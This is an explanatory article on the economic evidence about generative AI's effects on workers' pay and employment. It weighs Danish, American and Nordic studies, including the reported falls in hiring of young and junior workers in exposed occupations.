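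Unemployment in exposed and less exposed occupations had followed different paths long before ChatGPT, so an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison was not good enough. Chen and colleagues instead used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gave more weight to the less exposed occupations whose earlier unemployment trends best matched those of the exposed ones.

The $89 estimate is hard to accept as it stands. Between December 2022 and August 2025, average weekly earnings rose by $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and by about $60 in the rest. The difference is about $45, or half the estimate, so much of the estimate depends on how the method weights occupations and earlier months.

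A change in how the survey recorded high earnings may also have contributed. Until April 2024, it recorded weekly earnings above $2,884 as $2,884. After that, it used the average for the top 3% of earners, which is higher. This would raise average recorded pay in well-paid occupations even if nobody there got a rise. The exposed occupations were better paid, and their earnings rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025.

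Like other studies of exposure, this one doesn't show who used AI, but it could detect a pay rise across a whole occupation, which the Danish comparison would miss. Both results could therefore be right in principle, though the Danish study is better evidence of what happened to people who used AI.

### Why might pay have stayed the same?

One possible reason is that workers overestimated the time they saved, as other studies suggest some of them did. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this is the whole explanation, because workers recognised that AI had not affected their pay. But this doesn't tell us much, because a clerk can know what she earns and still misjudge how long a letter would have taken her without ChatGPT.

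Employers may also have kept the gain. In the simplest economic theory, firms compete for staff, so a worker who becomes more productive on her own initiative can get a matching pay rise, if necessary by threatening to leave. If the employer paid for the tool and the training, it can keep more of the benefit. On this theory, people who started using chatbots without encouragement should have had the largest pay rises. But they reported saving only 2.2% of their hours on average, so even a matching rise would have been close to the limit of what the study could detect.

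Actual pay negotiations are less favourable to AI users. A marketing assistant who uses ChatGPT without telling her manager can't easily cite it when she asks for a raise. Her employer may not know that she has become faster, and a rival employer wouldn't know.

Collective agreements could also hold pay in place, but they differ a great deal between occupations. The table shows how pay is set for workers under such agreements:

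| Occupation | Mostly set centrally | Central minimum, rest negotiated at the firm | Negotiated at the firm | Average time saving reported by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Office clerks | 35% | 5% | 58% | 2.2% |
| Financial advisers | 1% | 91% | 8% | 1.9% |
| Marketing professionals | 13% | 15% | 71% | 6.1% |
| Software developers | 0% | 0% | Almost 100% | 5.6% |

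Central pay scales are unlikely to be the main reason AI had no measurable effect on pay overall. Software developers and marketing professionals reported the largest time savings and mostly negotiate pay at their firm, yet AI had no measurable effect on their pay either. However, a small rise in one occupation could easily go unnoticed.

Humlum and Vestergaard also note that similar workers' earnings changed by very different amounts, which they take as a sign that pay was not rigid. This is weaker evidence, because earnings also change when someone goes part-time or works paid overtime, so it doesn't show that an employer could readily reward one person for using AI well.

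Workers may instead have taken the gain as easier or more interesting work. Someone who no longer has to write dull reminder letters may be happy to stay on the same salary. Suh and Oh's Korean survey partly fits this, since users said they spent slightly more of their time at work on leisure. In Denmark, however, only about a fifth of users said chatbots had made them happier at work, and few expected to spend saved time on breaks. Easier or more interesting work may therefore explain why some people didn't ask for more money, but probably not why most didn't.

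None of these explanations is needed, because if time savings are modest and the usual share of the gain reaches pay, the effect on pay would already be too small to detect. If the savings are overstated, the effect would be even smaller.

### Is the gain only delayed?

A more hopeful explanation is the productivity J-curve, in which firms are still investing the time they save and the gains come later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the curve in 2021. They attribute the early dip in measured productivity to official statistics, which count the hours spent reorganising but mostly don't count the redesigned process as output.

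Suppose 100 office workers save 3% of their time and spend all of it connecting a chatbot to the firm's customer records. At first, the firm sells no more than before, so it has no extra revenue to share with staff. A year later, the chatbot handles routine enquiries, the same workers serve more customers, and pay may rise.

Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of this in the training that employers provided and in the new tasks of checking AI and fitting it into workflows. But the amount of such work looks small. Judging by the mix of new tasks, only 2% or 3% of users were fitting AI into workflows, and they would have had to do so more or less full time to use up a 3% time saving across all users. Training and informal experimenting would add to the total, but the survey didn't measure the hours spent on either.

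If the J-curve is right, productivity should pick up as firms finish reorganising. Humlum and Vestergaard cite firm data published in 2026, in which Ivan Yotzov and colleagues found that generative AI was widespread but that firms saw little effect on their productivity. This finding fits the flat part of a J-curve and a permanently small gain equally well.

Records from software companies are more encouraging. By April 2026, the programmers that He and colleagues studied had doubled the number of code changes they completed, and reorganisation might remove the review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found elsewhere. But neither study shows that programmers were paid more as a result, and a company that completes twice as many code changes doesn't necessarily sell twice as much.

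National productivity figures for 2026 aren't a precise test either. The time that AI saved American workers rose from 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If every extra hour saved had gone into equally productive work, this would have added only about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Ordinary economic swings can easily hide or produce a change of that size.

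## Did workplaces that adopted AI employ fewer people?

By the end of 2024, Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut jobs relative to workplaces that didn't. Jobs for workers in their early twenties fell, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that they fell no more at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Most later studies also find that adopting AI has not reduced firms' total employment, but the best of them finds that it led firms to hire fewer junior programmers.

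### What happened at workplaces that encouraged chatbots

Because chatbots save time, an employer could leave jobs unfilled when people quit. The workers who stay would have normal pay and hours, so comparing individual users would miss the lost jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also followed whole workplaces, using the employment records of everyone who worked there.

They compared how workplaces with and without encouragement had changed since November 2022:

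| Outcome | Measurable difference | Effects the data rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours in the surveyed occupation | None | Above 2% |
| Share of employees aged 22 to 25 | None | Above a third of a percentage point |
| Hires and departures | None | Above 0.5% of employment a month |
| Hours of existing staff | None | Not stated |

"Existing staff" are people who worked there continuously from January 2021 to November 2022. The researchers kept following them after they left, so a clerk who lost her job and didn't find another would have lowered the average. Existing staff at workplaces that encouraged AI use were no more likely than others to have left their occupation. The results were similar where employers also provided a chatbot and training.

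The limit on hires is 0.5% a month, which adds up to 6% a year, so a workplace with 100 employees could hire six fewer people a year without the difference being clear in that row. The result for hours is stronger evidence, because unless departures also fell, the missing hires would soon reduce total hours by more than 2%.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The concern about young workers comes mainly from an American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from the payroll company ADP. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. This estimate adjusts for changes that affected a whole firm, such as cuts across all jobs. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. The paper's first version, from August 2025,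 had put the decline at 13%.

The gap has since widened. In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By this measure, which is simpler than the earlier ones, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving.

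Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, including among software developers, lawyers, marketing professionals and IT support specialists. People aged 22 to 25 held about 8% of the jobs in the 11 occupations in October 2022, and their share had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points by December 2024.

Other Nordic studies show much the same pattern. According to AI Sweden (2026), Sweden's national centre for applied AI, youth employment in exposed occupations had fallen by as much as 5.5% by early 2025, while employment of people over 50 had risen. A Norwegian study found a similar tendency, but it was too small to be statistically significant, according to NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. CEFAU's *AI and Its Impact on Jobs, Skill Requirements, and Wages*, a research brief from Aarhus University that applies the evidence to Denmark, describes a significant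 drop in employment among young people in exposed occupations but no fall in the total number of jobs.

All of these studies compare occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces, and the decline was not concentrated in those that encouraged chatbots.

### How much of the Danish decline could AI explain?

Humlum and Vestergaard calculate an upper limit. Their estimate of the effect on the share of young workers is close to zero, but the margin of error allows a fall of up to 0.33 percentage points at encouraging workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots. If every one of them had experienced the largest possible fall, the overall share would have dropped by:

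0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

This is just under a quarter of the 0.6-point decline. The 43% is a share of workers, but Humlum and Vestergaard say the share of workplaces is similar.

The calculation assumes that AI had no effect on jobs at the other 57% of workplaces, which is doubtful. About four in ten workers used chatbots even where their employer did nothing to encourage it. If their use also affected hiring, part of the effect would occur in both groups and not show up in the comparison.

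Suppose instead that the effect on young workers depends on how many people at a workplace have used a chatbot. Encouragement raised that share by only 36 percentage points. If a difference of 36 points could reduce the share of young workers by 0.33 points, then a workplace where everyone had used a chatbot could lose 0.92 points. About 60% of all workers had used one, so the overall loss could be as large as 0.55 points. Counting only people who used a chatbot at least weekly gives a somewhat lower limit:

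| Assumption | Largest fall the data allow | Share of the 0.6-point decline |
|---|---|---|
| AI matters only where employers encourage it | 0.14 points | 24% |
| The effect depends on the number of weekly users | 0.41 points | 68% |
| The effect depends on the number of people who have ever used a chatbot | 0.55 points | 92% |

The last row is extreme, since someone who tried ChatGPT twice is unlikely to have left a graduate without a job. None of these figures estimates AI's effect, and the data are equally compatible with no effect. But "at most a quarter" applies only to employers' encouragement, and the study's limit on the effect of AI use in general is looser.

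### What else could the comparison miss?

A law firm that hasn't yet bought a chatbot might still leave a trainee post empty because its partners expect AI to do the work next year. If firms with and without AI all did this, young people would lose jobs because of AI, but the two groups of workplaces would look the same. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes and the state of the economy as possible reasons for the decline.

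Jobs can also disappear at a firm whose customers start using AI. If a company writes its own advertisements with ChatGPT and stops paying an agency, the agency loses the work whether or not the agency itself encourages chatbot use. There is some evidence that this happens to freelancers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research finding that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. In another study, Ryan Stevens of the American payments company Ramp found that firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers cut that spending and took up AI. They spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending.

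Although the study could detect a department that shrank, it would also have missed any that had already closed, because Humlum and Vestergaard invited people who worked in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024. For example, a company that had replaced its whole customer support department with a chatbot in 2023 would have had no customer support staff to invite.

Some employers may also have begun encouraging workers to use chatbots only shortly before the survey. The records end in December 2024, so these employers would have had little time to change how many people they hired.

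### Did AI cause the American decline?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. Other economists think the decline has a different cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue against attributing it to AI because hiring of technical staff began to fall in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, as the US central bank was rapidly raising interest rates. Morgan Frank and colleagues make a similar point about timing in a January 2026 paper, *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

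Remote work is another possible cause. Companies whose staff work from home may prefer experienced people who need less supervision. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research by Lambert and Schindler in which accounting for remote work considerably weakened the apparent effect of AI in some settings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for remote work, partly with data from Lambert and Schindler, and the gap they had found persisted.

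In their update, they acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records.

On the other hand, the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. Higher interest rates may well explain how the decline began, but they don't explain well why it has continued, and they would not obviously produce this difference between occupations.

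In Sweden, a weaker economy was the main reason for the overall fall in job advertisements, according to *AI tycks göra det svårt för unga att få första jobbet*, the research institute Ratio's account of a study of the whole workforce up to June 2025. But Magnus Lodefalk, one of the researchers, thinks generative AI accounts for at least part of the fall in youth employment.

### What newer studies of AI adopters find

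Studies of firms that adopted AI support the Danish result for total employment but cast some doubt on the result for young workers. The most convincing is Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which measures the effect of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code and answers programmers' questions. It covers 5,414 mostly large firms in the Americas and Europe up to June 2025. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

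Firms that adopted Copilot differed from other firms before it existed. They had hired unusually fast in 2021 and then slowed down. Raymond and Dillon show that a simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters around ChatGPT's launch produces contradictory results. Hiring of technical staff was 10% lower among adopters, but the number of technical staff was 7% higher. Humlum and Vestergaard use a similar method, but the problem is less serious in their study because the Danish workplaces had followed similar trends before ChatGPT.

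Raymond and Dillon got around this problem by using the dates of contract reviews. All the firms already paid GitHub to store their code, and they met its sales staff regularly to review the contract. A large firm needs its lawyers, security experts and buyers to approve new software, and a review brings them together anyway, so firms with early reviews were more likely to adopt Copilot early. The firms had scheduled these reviews before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

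One year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical staff each month. For firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, this implies a 29% fall in technical hiring, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. The reviews did not affect hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals, and reviews held before Copilot's launch did not affect technical hiring. Both results make it unlikely that the reviews just coincided with budget cuts.

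Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers did not change. Firms did not lay off more people, and their total technical staff had not shrunk measurably after a year, though it may shrink later. The average firm had roughly 1,000 technical employees, so 16 fewer hires a quarter would leave its technical staff about 6% smaller after a full year at that rate, unless fewer people left.

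This result is compatible with the Danish one. A fall of 16 hires a quarter is about 0.5% of technical staff a month, which is at the limit of what the Danish comparison could rule out for all 11 occupations together. The Danish margin of error is wider for software developers alone. Only about 5% of Danish developers were aged 22 to 25 in 2022, and office clerks made up half of the young workers in the 11 occupations. Hiring of junior developers could therefore easily have fallen a lot without changing the Danish average much.

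Raymond and Dillon also found evidence for the economic explanation. At firms that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate for technical staff fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. They attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to conditions that affected these occupations generally.

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, found the opposite for young workers. They used data on payments to AI companies by 21,559 American firms that use Ramp, where two of the researchers work. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Over the next two years, the top third of adopters by AI spending per employee grew their staff by 10% and their entry-level staff by 12%. The other adopters had no significant change.

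Adopters in that study were already growing faster than other firms. Kharazian and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing them with firms that adopted later, but a company may still buy AI because it has just won new customers and is about to expand. Raymond and Dillon's use of review dates avoids this problem, so their result is better evidence of AI's effect on hiring, at least among programmers at large firms.

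Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues found in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) that adopting AI in Europe raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years.

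These studies don't follow the workplaces in the Danish survey, so they can't show whether those that encouraged chatbot use began hiring fewer people after 2024.
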